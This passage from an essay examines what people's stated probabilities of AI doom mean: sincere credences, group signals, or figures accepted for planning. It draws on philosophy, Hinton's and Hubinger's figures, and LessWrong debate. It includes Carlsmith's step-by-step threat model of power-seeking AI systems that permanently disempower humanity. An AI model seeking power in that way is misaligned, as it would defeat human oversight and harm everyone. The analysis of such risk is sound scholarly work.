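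Funkhouser also described two ways such a signal can mislead. A religious hypocrite fakes the belief, whereas a climate sceptic may be sincere but still be an unreliable Republican. Similarly, someone might claim a p(doom) of 50% without believing it, or sincerely believe it but do nothing to help the campaigners who welcomed them because of it.

### When the signal may not be a belief

Other writers doubt that such statements express beliefs at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and one of the best-known people warning of AI catastrophe, uses "proper belief" only for whatever controls what a person expects to happen. He once watched a pagan woman on a discussion panel tell a long creation story about a primordial cow with evident pride. He concluded that she was cheering for paganism, much as a football fan holds up a banner. Booch's oxygen comparison could also be a form of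 cheering, for the side opposed to Yudkowsky's.

In *Belief as Attire*, Yudkowsky argued that people can wear beliefs like a group uniform, a comparison he borrowed from Hanson, and state them with passion because they feel they belong to the group. If so, a speaker who gives a p(doom) of 90% with visible fear may still not expect to die.

Williams gave an example of cheering that concerns human extinction. Before the 2020 American election, a poll asked Democrats whether they would prefer Donald Trump's re-election or a giant meteor that extinguished all human life. They chose the meteor by 62% to 38%. Williams thought almost none of them believed the meteor would be better, and they used the question to show which side they were on.

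In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (2014), the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen proposed that religion involves a separate attitude, which he called "religious credence". He did not mean a degree of belief. In his account, factual beliefs guide behaviour everywhere and give way to evidence, while religious credences guide behaviour only in religious settings and resist evidence. A p(doom) of this kind would affect how its holder behaved at a meeting on AI safety but not how they chose a pension.

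Levy, in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, answered that ordinary factual beliefs also lapse in some settings, and that supernatural beliefs often guide conduct outside religious settings. A driver who knows that speeding kills may still speed when late for work. So the pension alone wouldn't prove that the p(doom) wasn't a belief. In *Believing in Shmeliefs*, Levy (2024) added another possibility, a "shmelief", which starts as playful imagining and becomes so absorbing that the person mistakes it for belief. This could happen to someone who has spent years writing stories about AI takeovers.

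### Sincere credences with social causes

Suppose a woman with a p(doom) of 5% joins a lab where most people say 30%. A year later she says 30% too, and writes the same number in her diary. She is reporting her credence honestly. If she had joined a start-up where everyone laughed at the question, she might be saying 2% just as sincerely.

Her figure depends on two links, one from the evidence to her credence and one from her credence to the number she states. A strategic speaker breaks the second link by stating a number that differs from their credence. She reports her credence accurately, but the first link may be weak, because she might have moved to 30% whatever the evidence was. A figure can therefore be a true report of a credence and still be a product of social reward, so showing that she is sincere doesn't settle how much her number reflects the evidence about AI.

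Her colleagues' influence needn't be a distortion. They may have shown her good arguments, and if they know more than she does, their opinions are also evidence. Their influence would be a distortion if she had changed her estimate just as much in response to their approval alone.

### Making a signalling explanation testable

Signalling explanations can seem to fit any figure. A p(doom) of 90% could signal loyalty to people worried about AI, 0% could signal contempt for them, and 10% could signal that the speaker is serious but respectable. Refusing to give a number could signal sophistication. An explanation that fits opposite answers equally well gives no reason to expect the one the speaker gave.

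Hanson invited this complaint when he told the economist Tyler Cowen that signalling accounts for well over 90% of human behaviour in a rich society. Asked in Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep. 35)* which voluntary activities have least to do with signalling, he answered "scratching your butt". Williams noticed that people easily explain away their opponents' beliefs as signalling but find it nearly impossible to do the same with their own.

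Anyone who explains p(doom) figures as signals should specify, before looking at the figures, who the audience is, what the reward is, which figure earns it, and what the speaker would have answered without the reward. *Explaining costly religious practices* says that a signalling explanation has to assume what senders and receivers gain from each course of action, and that they shift towards whatever benefits them more. Econlib faulted Simler and Hanson's account of religion for leaving it unclear whether religion is useful now or only used to be.

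Williams suggested four signs that a belief works as a social signal, though no single sign is enough. The belief is specific to a group, people advertise it widely, it is most common among those with the most to gain from showing loyalty, and it has surprisingly little effect on what else they believe and do. He illustrated the last sign with "pizzagate", a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizzeria. Of the tens of thousands who professed to believe it, most of those who did anything left one-star reviews, and hardly any went to check or called the police.

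Some of the signs that a belief is a social signal are hard to apply to p(doom). Williams expected a group-specific belief to be one that outsiders have little reason to hold, but the two sides dispute whether outsiders have reason to fear AI. Wide advertising doesn't help tell published figures apart either, because all of them are public.

The incentive to show loyalty is a more promising explanation. To test it, researchers could record people's private figures before they join a laboratory, after a year there and after they leave, along with what they say in public and which arguments they have read. If newcomers are hiding their views, their public and private figures will differ. If approval is shaping their beliefs, both figures will move towards the local norm, especially among people whose jobs depend on approval, and will drift back after they leave. The explanation would be weakened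 if secure senior staff moved as far as newcomers, or if people moved only after meeting new arguments. The same study would work at a company where the norm is 0%.

Levy noted that the theories also differ on how a signal relates to behavior. Either kind of signal may resist evidence, but one that is a genuine belief, as Funkhouser thinks, should still guide what the person does, while one that isn't a belief may not. A man who kept his p(doom) at 60% through years of reassuring news and arranged his life around that figure would fit Funkhouser's theory better than Yudkowsky's comparison with a football banner.

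## Accepting a working probability versus believing it

A person can also use a number without believing it and without wanting to impress anyone. For example, a committee chair might set p(doom) at 20% for a planning exercise, or a campaigner might argue "suppose it's only 1%". Philosophers call this attitude acceptance and distinguish it from belief.

### Belief and acceptance

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers generally use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case or regarding it as true. People can't usually adopt this attitude at will. Someone offered a million pounds to believe that the Moon is hollow might want to and still fail. But a lawyer can decide to treat her client as innocent for the length of a trial, whatever she privately thinks.

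In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. On his account, belief is involuntary and comes in degrees, whereas acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. So someone with a credence of 0.2 in doom has a weak degree of belief in it, while someone who accepts a p(doom) of 20% has fully adopted the premise "doom is 20% likely" and could have any degree of belief in doom itself. Cohen also thought that accepting premises commits a person to accepting whatever follows from them, but that belief carries no such commitment.

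He asked whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors believe or what they accept, and he asked the same about assertions in general. A juror who is sure of a man's guilt because of a newspaper story the judge excluded can honestly vote to acquit him. If p(doom) figures worked like verdicts, a speaker could honestly state one that wasn't her credence. But everyone in a courtroom knows the rules for verdicts, whereas a senator who asks a researcher for her p(doom) will assume she believes the answer.

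Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that what a person accepts can depend on the situation. He imagined planning a building project when each subcontractor can give only a range of costs. To decide whether he can afford the whole job at once, he takes it for granted that every cost will be at the top of its range. If he were offered a bet on the final total, with a prize for the closest guess, he would use lower figures. His beliefs about the costs depend on the evidence and are the same in both situations, but he accepts higher figures when planning because running out of money halfway through is much worse than having some left over. Bratman also denied that acceptance is mere supposition or pretence, since the planner will actually sign contracts based on these figures.

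People sometimes accept their best guess rather than the most cautious figure. In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Alston described a general who has to position his troops without knowing where the enemy is. He picks the likeliest arrangement of enemy forces and acts on it, though he is far from believing it. A working probability of doom could be a planner's best guess or the highest figure the planner finds credible, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

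In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen held that accepting a scientific theory means believing that it is right about everything observable and making a partly practical commitment to working with it. A physicist can accept a theory of quarks in this sense while remaining agnostic about whether quarks exist. This account is hard to apply to a bare p(doom), which has few observable consequences before doom itself, but it applies better to a theory of how AI systems might come to seek power. A researcher could believe that such a theory correctly predicts how systems behave in tests, and build her work around it, without having a view on whether AI systems will ever take over.

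Will Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* (2018) describes endorsement, a more recent concept related to acceptance. Researchers who endorse an unproven theory defend it and plan their research around it, but they needn't think it is probably true. One good reason to endorse a theory is that a field makes more progress when its members pursue rival ideas. Endorsement is therefore voluntary and specific to research, and it serves the truth indirectly, through the work of the whole field. On this view, a researcher with a credence of 30% could reasonably defend a 90% p(doom) at a seminar to test the case for it. Giving the senator the same figure without explaining that they only endorse it would be misleading.

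### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton has given two figures that seem to separate belief from acceptance. Answering questions in June 2024 at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He considered 10–20% plausible after taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

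Writers on forecasting would call the figure above 50% his *independent impression*, the probability he reaches from his own reasoning before giving weight to other people's views. They would call 10–20% his *all-things-considered view*, the probability he holds after weighing those views. Hinton's wording doesn't quite fit these labels, because if other people's opinions had fully persuaded him, he would no longer think the risk was above 50%. He may have still believed the higher figure and accepted the lower one as suitable for public use. A commenter on *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* recalls him saying at the same session that he did outreach instead of safety research, which may have given him a motive to use the lower figure.

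But people also say "I think" about impressions they have learned to distrust. A pilot flying through cloud may feel that the plane is level while the instruments show it turning. She might say "I'd swear we're level" and still correct the turn, because her credence follows the instruments. If Hinton deferred to his colleagues' opinions in the same way, his credence was 10–20%.

His other interviews make the lower figure harder to interpret. In March 2023, according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* (2023), he joked that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was between "naught percent and 100 percent". By April 2025 he was giving 10–20%, which Fortune reported as a "wild guess". That June, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he called both LeCun's and Yudkowsky's positions extreme, said he would bet on something in between, and described his 10–20% as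 "just gut". A month later he gave 20% within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, and called that a gut feeling too. He also spoke of "gut feeling" in the August 2026 CNN interview that Scribner reported.

This doesn't match what he said at METR. There, he put his own judgement above 50% and lowered it to 10–20% to allow for other people's opinions. In the later interviews, he called 10–20% his gut feeling. The lower figure may have come to feel right to him after a year of repeating it, or he may have used "gut" for any number he hadn't calculated.

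He gave the BBC a fuller explanation in September 2026. He said the probability was hard to estimate because humanity had never met a technology that might soon be more intelligent than people, the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026) reported. He also said it would be silly to put it at only 1%. These remarks are compatible, since someone who can't choose between 5% and 50% can still be confident that 1% is too low. He seems to believe the probability lies somewhere in a wide range, and to use 10% as a convenient figure to represent it.

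Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and that all his predictions had been wrong. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, reported Hinton's answer that he wasn't predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk. He said nobody would board a bus after being told it had a 10% chance of crashing. The argument would be just as good with 5% or 20%, so Hinton can use 10% as a premise in an argument for caution without thinking it more accurate than those figures.

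### The arithmetic of deference

Hinton hasn't explained how he got from over 50% to 10–20%. There are several ways to combine estimates, and they can give very different answers. Suppose a researcher's own view is 50% and she gives equal weight to a colleague who says 5%. The simple average is

(50% + 5%) / 2 = 27.5%.

She could instead average the log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 5% to odds of 5/95, or 1/19. Averaging the logarithms of two odds is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root:

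√(1 × 1/19) ≈ 0.229.

To turn odds back into a probability, she divides them by one plus themselves. Here 0.229/1.229 gives about 19%.

The two methods differ most when someone gives an extreme figure.

| Figures combined | Simple average | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 5% | 27.5% | 19% |
| 50% and 0.01% | 25% | 1% |
| 50% and 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 99.999999% and 0.01% | 50% | 99% |

Whether the colleague says 5% or 0.01% barely changes a simple average, but it greatly changes a log-odds average, and a single 0% makes the log-odds average 0% whatever everyone else says. The last row combines Yampolskiy's March 2024 figure with LeCun's. Its log-odds average is 99% only because Yampolskiy's figure has more nines than LeCun's has zeros. If either man chose his digits for emphasis, averaging log-odds means counting that emphasis as evidence.

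Averaging log-odds has an advantage when new evidence arrives. Suppose a test result doubles the odds of doom for both people. If they average their log-odds, they reach about 31% whether they combine their views before or after updating on the result. If they average their probabilities instead, they reach 43% if they combine first and 38% if they update first.

Deferring to colleagues doesn't by itself produce any particular number, because the result also depends on the weights. If the people Hinton knows average about 5% and his own view is 50%, a weighted arithmetic mean of 10–20% would mean that he gave his own view between a ninth and a third of the weight. If he averaged log-odds instead, his view would have between about a quarter and about half of the weight.

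The researcher can calculate 19% without coming to believe it, so the calculation doesn't show whether her credence is 50%, 27.5% or 19%. Her choice between prizes does, because that choice defines a credence. Nobody could collect a prize after extinction, so let the event be a failed attempt by an AI system to seize control of a country by 2040. Suppose her own view of that event is 50% and her colleague's is 5%. If she would be indifferent between a prize for the event and the same prize for drawing a red ball from an urn with 19 red balls in 100, her credence is 19%, and 50% is the credence she would have had if she had never heard her colleague's opinion. If she would still demand 50 red balls, her credence is 50%, and she has accepted 19% without believing it.

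Independent impressions are still worth stating, because deference can count the same opinion twice. Suppose the researcher averages her 50% with her colleague's 5% and announces 27.5%. If he mistakes this for her independent impression and averages it with his 5%, he gets about 16%, which gives her reasoning a quarter of the weight instead of the half he intended.

Deference also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If a listener at 5% averages his figure with the researcher's, he will end up at 27.5% when she says 50%. She would have to say 95% to bring him to 50%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who described deferring "at a discount" to AI experts and ending up near 5%, worried that such discounts encourage extreme figures. Another commenter agreed that the incentive could exist but hadn't seen people act on it.

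### Numbers accepted for planning and argument

Organisations often have to plan for a risk before their members agree on how likely it is. In its 2023 statement on planning for advanced AI, quoted in *Will AI kill everyone?*, OpenAI acknowledged that some people in the field think the risks are fictitious. It said it would be delighted if they were right, but "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". Because this policy commits the company to a way of acting rather than a credence, staff who put the risk at 1% and staff who put it at 40% could both work under it.

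In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that isn't aligned with human values at one in ten over the next hundred years. He described his estimates as his overall degrees of belief and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means about 3% to 30%. The 10% is therefore Ord's credence, but many of his readers use it as a working probability. Someone who needs a number for a spreadsheet can multiply Ord's 10% by the number of lives at stake without having examined his reasons. If several organisations do this, their agreement on 10% is no evidence that their staff independently believe it.

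The philosopher Joe Carlsmith showed how he reached his figure. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened:

- It becomes possible to build highly capable AI systems that plan and pursue goals (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
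- It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but are still attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage (65%).
- They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40%).
- This amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Raising just the two 40% estimates to 60% would give nearly 12%. A reader can accept all six numbers for the sake of argument and still feel that 5% is far too high or too low. She then has to decide whether to distrust the feeling or one of the steps. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to above 10%, so he didn't treat the product as binding.

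In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith described how a gut feeling can lag behind a stated number. He had argued for years that the danger was real, but it became vivid to him only as AI systems improved, even though he had expected them to improve. He argued that people who expect such a change should make it now. A woman who says 10% today, but is sure she will say 40% after talking to a very advanced system, should say 40% now. She can reasonably stay at 10% if she thinks she has a one-in-four chance of moving to 40% and a three-in-four chance of dropping to zero, which averages to 10%. Van Fraassen had defended a similar rule linking present and future opinions in *Belief and the Will* (1984).

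Carlsmith's experience raises a problem for Cohen's definition. If belief is a disposition to feel that something is true, Carlsmith believed what he felt in his gut and only accepted his carefully reasoned 5%. By the same definition, Hinton's "just gut" 10–20% is a belief, although he calls it a wild guess. If credence is instead measured by choices between prizes, Carlsmith's could have been 5% all along, and his fear just took longer to match it. People can know that flying is safe and still grip the armrests. Measuring credence by choices suits p(doom) better, because the strength of a feeling doesn't correspond to any definite percentage.

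A speaker who argues "suppose it's only 1%" commits herself to less than any of these people, because she need only believe that the probability is at least that high. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this kind of argument when it treats a 5% chance of killing everyone on the planet as reason enough for extreme alarm. Yudkowsky's own figure is above 95%, so anyone who took the 5% for his credence would be badly wrong. For him it is a supposition, in Bratman's sense, though a reader who planned around it would be accepting it.

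Such an argument persuades only people who already agree with its minimum probability. Removing a tenth of a 1% risk would save about eight million lives on average, as in Gowers's calculation, but removing a tenth of a 0.01% risk would save only 80,000. Someone who shares LeCun's view can therefore accept the reasoning but reject the premise. People may also use a small round number, such as the modest-sounding "only 1%", to mean "I can't rule it out". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that people often use 5% this way, and asked why they settle on one in 20 instead of one in 1,000.

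### Does acting on a number make it a credence?

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in the 1920s that degrees of belief can be measured by the bets a person is willing to make. This suggests an objection to the distinction between accepting a probability and believing it. Suppose a minister says that she merely accepts a 10% p(doom), but she spends billions on AI safety because of it and would change the policy if the number fell. If a credence is whatever probability guides a person's choices, she seems to believe the figure as well as accept it.

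One reply is that a choice depends on the stakes as well as the probability. If a programme would remove a tenth of the risk, a minister who puts the risk at 10% and counts eight billion lives expects it to save 80 million. A colleague who puts the risk at 2%, but also counts future generations and so values survival five times as highly, reaches the same total. They would approve the same budget despite having very different credences. The urn test avoids this problem because the prize is the same for both bets.

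Another reply draws on Bratman's example of the builder. A credence is supposed to guide every decision it bears on, whereas a working probability guides only some. The minister might use 10% to set the safety budget because underspending would be the worse mistake, yet give 3% when an adviser asks for her most accurate forecast. She would revise the 3% in response to new evidence, but she could revise the 10% without any, simply because she had changed her mind about which mistake is worse.

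The objector can answer that this makes acceptance unnecessary, because the builder's belief that the costs fall within a certain range and his rule of planning for the top of it explain everything he does. That may be right, but it doesn't make the top figure his credence. Cresto's *Belief and contextual acceptance* instead describes how people can rationally shift their probabilities from one context to another. On that account, 10% could more easily be the minister's genuine probability while she sets the budget, but a senator who asks for her p(doom) would also have to ask what she is using it for.

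The objection does succeed against someone who uses the same number for every purpose. If the minister used 10% when setting the budget, giving her most accurate forecast and deciding how much to save for old age, then 10% would be her credence, even if she insisted that she had only accepted it.

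## What researchers and forum writers say their figures mean

Many people who state a p(doom), or refuse to, have explained why. Their explanations are good evidence of what they intended, such as which event they had in mind and whether they wanted to alarm anyone. They are weaker evidence of sincerity, since an honest speaker and a careful strategist would both insist that they meant what they said. If Williams is right that people adopt some beliefs to win approval without noticing, asking them won't reveal that motive either. An explanation is most credible when it doesn't suit the person giving it, for example when someone worried about AI admits that others who share the worry trade figures for social reasons.

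### Hubinger's reply to Coxon

In his resignation thread, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives toned down their fears for the press. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces Hubinger's reply of 9 September. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He also gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and wasn't clearly on track to solve the problem.

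Much of this wording suits a report of a credence. Hubinger named an event, the death of all humans, and a time span, which many speakers leave out. The word "personally" separated his estimate from the previous sentence, where he used "we" and said only that his colleagues think AI *could* kill everyone. But ">10%" is a lower bound, which credences of 11% and 80% both satisfy. People who want to warn often give a lower bound, because it is enough to show that a danger exceeds what anyone should tolerate. His remark about having no plan also gave readers a reason to worry. If the post was a warning, it was the kind Searle illustrated with the charging bull, since Hubinger didn't ask readers to do anything.

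Hubinger also seems to have been vouching that people in the laboratories mean what they say. Coxon had raised that question, and Hubinger answered by repeating the word "earnestly" and putting a number on his own belief. If his credence were actually 1%, he would have misled readers about the sincerity he was vouching for. The credence reading is therefore more plausible for his figure than for one mentioned casually at a party. He was also publicly siding with a former colleague, which he could do and still be sincere.

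Reporters altered the figure as they passed it on. Shendruk reported Hubinger's figure as "by 2030", although his ten years run to 2036. The earlier date may have come from Coxon, who had written about the end of the decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, changed a minimum of 10% to a flat 10% and added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the reply. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared the figure with the New York Jets' odds of reaching the play-offs, as if both were betting odds.

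Commentators disagreed less about Coxon's motives than about his number. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, remarked that no public relations team would have approved the post, which counts against the theory that it was marketing. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, pointed out that two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, had called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Marcus, a cognitive scientist who thinks the extinction scenarios are fantasy, still saw good reason to believe that people at some of the companies hold these fears. He disputed their expertise, on the grounds that skill at building AI doesn't teach anyone how a species might go extinct. His concession is stronger evidence of sincerity than a supporter's assurance would be, because calling the fears fake would have suited his argument.

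Others suspected a strategy. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, wrote that the AI industry itself had imposed the extinction story. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel said he thought Coxon's fear was heartfelt but also part of an organised group's media campaign. If he is right about both, exposing the campaign wouldn't show that the fear was insincere.

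Two of Hubinger's sharpest critics did not accuse him of insincerity. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, described such figures as subjective credences based mostly on judgement. He objected that journalists and the public take "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title as an expert estimate, as they would an epidemiologist's. He wanted laboratory staff to warn people without using numbers. Without numbers, however, readers can't tell someone who puts the risk at 0.1% from someone who puts it at 50%, since both might say that AI could kill everyone.

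In *The contagion of fear* (The Observation Deck, 2026), the computer engineer Bryan Cantrill describes a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends ran into a room full of students writing term papers and shouted that a computer virus was spreading. People pulled out cables and lost their work, and some didn't believe the pranksters when they admitted the truth. Cantrill doesn't accuse Coxon or Hubinger of a similar lie. On his account, the fear is a sincere credence with a social cause. He thinks Coxon probably caught his fear from other people and passed it on, and that the number of frightened experts then starts to look like evidence.

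### Yudkowsky's "astrological sign"

The writer of the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* had assumed that Yudkowsky more or less invented the concept, and was surprised to find him asking people to stop using it. Yudkowsky said he had spent two decades trying to stop people from swapping made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI at parties, only for them to start swapping p(doom) instead. He gave five objections:

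- People need the probability of doom given particular actions, rather than one overall number.
- People with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how events would unfold.
- His own intuitions are rough log-odds, and forcing a mind to express them as a number may do it violence.
- Most people lack the basic training in calibration and prediction markets that they would need to state such a number meaningfully.
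- In practice the number works as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think about the facts without social pressure.

To illustrate his point about log-odds, suppose a woman feels that doom is ten times as likely as survival, but that she could be off by a factor of ten either way. Her odds range from 1:1 to 100:1, or 50% to 99% as probabilities. If she says "91%", the midpoint in log-odds, she sounds far more definite than she feels.

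To show how stating a forecast can affect the outcome, another LessWrong writer imagined telling his wife that he saw an 8% chance of their divorcing within five years. She might think he had stopped believing in the marriage and answer with 14%, which would raise his own estimate. He would have done better to ask whether she wanted to stay married. Similarly, if the head of a laboratory predicts that rivals won't slow down, they may conclude that she doesn't intend to slow down either.

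Of Yudkowsky's objections, only the comparison with astrology supports the view that the figures are social signals. The others would hold even if everyone reported their credences honestly. He is also describing what he has seen other people do, and he does not count how often they do it. Still, he is one of the people most closely associated with high estimates, so he had little to gain from the comparison.

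One commenter observed that people with a high p(doom) often advise ignoring anyone whose number is too low, and that people with a low p(doom) often advise ignoring anyone whose number is too high. When people use the number to decide whom to listen to, it works as a social signal. But it's also reasonable to pay less attention to someone who seems badly wrong, so the same habit could come from honest disagreement.

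Yudkowsky suggested that people ask one another for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction. Commenters asked whose policy he meant, whether several partial measures could count, and how low the risk had to fall before extinction counted as prevented. One defender said the last question was like objecting that a new hinge had only some probability of fixing a door. His opponent answered that doors are far easier than the future, and that someone in 1920 could hardly have named the minimum policy that would keep Germany from invading France for 50 years, but could have said what would make peace more likely.

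The policy question can help detect signals because a person can easily pick up "30%" from friends, but needs some idea of the danger to explain why a treaty would prevent it and a licensing law wouldn't. However, groups also have favourite policies, so members could learn to recite those instead.

Yudkowsky's critics also included people who want the numbers. One wrote that it would be crazy to discuss AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate, and thought Yudkowsky was overconfident on the subject. Another, called Orthonormal, blamed the popularity of p(doom) on Yudkowsky's own essay "Death with Dignity", published on April Fools' Day 2022, which described humanity's chances as remote, in terms of log-odds. Yudkowsky replied that the essay was about fighting to change those odds and never stated an absolute number. A third commenter remembered people in the San Francisco Bay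 Area asking for p(doom) before the essay appeared.

### Refusing, attacking and defending the question

Neel Nanda, a researcher known for studying the inner workings of AI models, declined to give an interviewer his p(doom). *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes him as saying that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer and that routinely asking people for quick estimates makes the numbers seem more important than they are. The phrase "my answer" suggests that he has an estimate but won't assert it, which fits the rule that people should assert only what they know. His stated reasons are enough to explain his refusal, though refusing can also win admiration for sophistication.

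Another commenter avoids numbers because, he said, if a post contains one anywhere, about half the comments will be about the number instead of the argument. He thinks of a probability as a summary of his thoughts, and compares swapping p(doom)s to two people telling each other the averages of their secret lists of numbers. If both say "seven", they will probably assume they agree, though their lists may have no numbers in common.

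Isaac King argued that p(doom) is a shibboleth. A reader objected that believing AI might well kill everyone marks a person out far more strongly than using the term does. King answered that people react to short phrases more than to ideas. Talking favourably about eugenics makes a person hated, he said, whereas talking favourably about embryo selection gets a serious hearing. King's view implies that a researcher who says "we're gambling with our lives" should meet less hostility than one who says "my p(doom) is 20%", while the reader's view implies that both will meet the same hostility once listeners work out what the researcher believes. An experiment could settle this, but King offered only impressions from Twitter, including a joke he couldn't find again, that anyone whose p(doom) was too low would be barred from the effective altruists' "cuddle pile".

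Liron Shapira, the most committed defender of asking people for their p(doom), asks every guest on his interview show, *Doom Debates*, for theirs. He concedes that if everyone's answer lay between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be pointless. But he says that more than a third of his guests either reject the idea of giving a probability or choose something like 0.1%, and that their policy views often follow from this. So the question may yield only about one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a third of guests fall outside the range, learning whether a particular guest does gives 0.92 bits, which is close to that estimate.

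Shapira also says he made the question a regular segment partly because the phrase is catchy, so he asks it both to find out what guests believe and to attract an audience. His guests aren't a random sample, and they know from the show's name, *Doom Debates*, which number will make a lively episode.

A LessWrong commenter described researchers who chat cheerfully about technical work and never mention danger, though some of them think everyone will probably die. According to the commenter, when asked how high the risk is, they say "high", as a climate scientist would about climate change. When asked for a p(doom), they usually reveal how bad they think things are, sometimes after complaining about the question. If this is typical, it is another defence of the figures, because asking for a number brings out a credence that people conceal in ordinary conversation.

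### Extreme figures and wide ranges

Figures very close to 0% or 100% require extraordinary confidence in one's own reasoning. Suppose Yampolskiy has an argument that makes doom certain if it is sound, and suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving if it isn't. His probability of survival is then half the probability that the argument is wrong. To put doom at 99.999999%, he would have to put the chance of a mistake at one in 50 million. His later figure of 99.9% requires only one in 500. Nobody could judge an argument about future technology precisely enough to justify the earlier figure, so the extra nines seem to be there for emphasis. He may still sincerely believe that doom is nearly certain.

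LeCun's figure of under 0.01% can be examined the same way. Suppose he has an argument that rules out doom if it is sound, and that doom would be 10% likely if it isn't. To stay under 0.01%, he must put the chance of a mistake below one in 1,000. That is very confident, though much less extreme than one in 50 million. His comparison with an asteroid is a stronger claim than his number. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over the next hundred years, which is a hundredth of 0.01%. To go below that, LeCun would need to think his chance of a mistake was under one in 100,000. The comparison also works as emphasis, but in the opposite direction, because most listeners won't do this arithmetic and will take him to mean that the danger isn't worth planning for.

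Sometimes an extreme figure measures something other than the probability of doom. The LessWrong writer who imagined the divorce conversation said that in one sense his p(doom) is 100%, because he fails every time he tries to describe in detail how superintelligence could turn out well. He knows that 100% isn't a sensible credence, and his estimate drops a good deal once he allows for his own ignorance. He was honestly reporting how those attempts went, but anyone who took the 100% for his credence would greatly overestimate it.

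Wide ranges raise the opposite suspicion, that the speaker is avoiding the question. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, has given 10–90%. In odds, the top of that range is 81 times the bottom. The range still excludes both LeCun's figure and Yampolskiy's, and it places Leike on one side of Shapira's dividing line. His answer is imprecise, but it amounts to a substantive claim that doom is neither negligible nor inevitable.

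Aaronson's range of 5–50% is wide because it covers several questions. He said the answer depends on what counts as doom, and he might give a narrower range for each definition. An interviewer could test this by asking him about extinction alone. Leike may simply be unsure, in which case asking him to define his terms might not narrow his range.

One way to tell whether a range is a real estimate or a polite refusal to give one is to check whether it changes with new evidence. If a discovery doubled the odds of doom, a range of 10–90% should become about 18–95%. A speaker who kept saying 10–90% whatever the evidence would mean "I don't know". *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* still recommends ranges for most people, because words such as "probably" mean different things to different listeners, and a single figure can imply more precision than the speaker has.

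### Which motives people admit to

Several speakers have admitted to lowering a figure for an audience. Hinton told METR that he didn't state his higher number because other people thought the risk was lower. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* gives fellow forum users a range from almost 0% to almost 100%, but tells the average person "> 1%" and adds that a passenger plane with a 1% chance of crashing wouldn't take off. Anyone with a higher credence can truthfully say "more than 1%", but a listener could easily take the answer to mean about 1%. Coxon's claim that executives soften their language for the press describes the same habit in other people.

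Almost all the claims of exaggeration, by contrast, are about other people. Tyler suspected fundraisers, King suspected Twitter users and Ball suspected the industry. None of the speakers here admits to raising a number to impress friends. Perhaps exaggeration is rarer than its critics believe, but people also admit to tact more readily than to showing off, so the lack of confessions is weak evidence that nobody does it.

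Some people use the number privately, and even then they can be unsure what their own figure reflects. One forecaster on LessWrong wrote that when his p(doom) rose from 70% to 80%, he thought harder about whether he was doing the most useful work he could. When it fell to 60%, he felt more confident that his work could succeed. He then wondered whether he had this backwards and his confidence had changed the number.

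## Figures from company leaders, campaigners and officials

When the head of an AI company states a p(doom), the figure can affect the company's sales, its value and the laws it has to obey. Investors who state low figures and campaigners who state high ones also have something to gain.

### What the leaders said, and when

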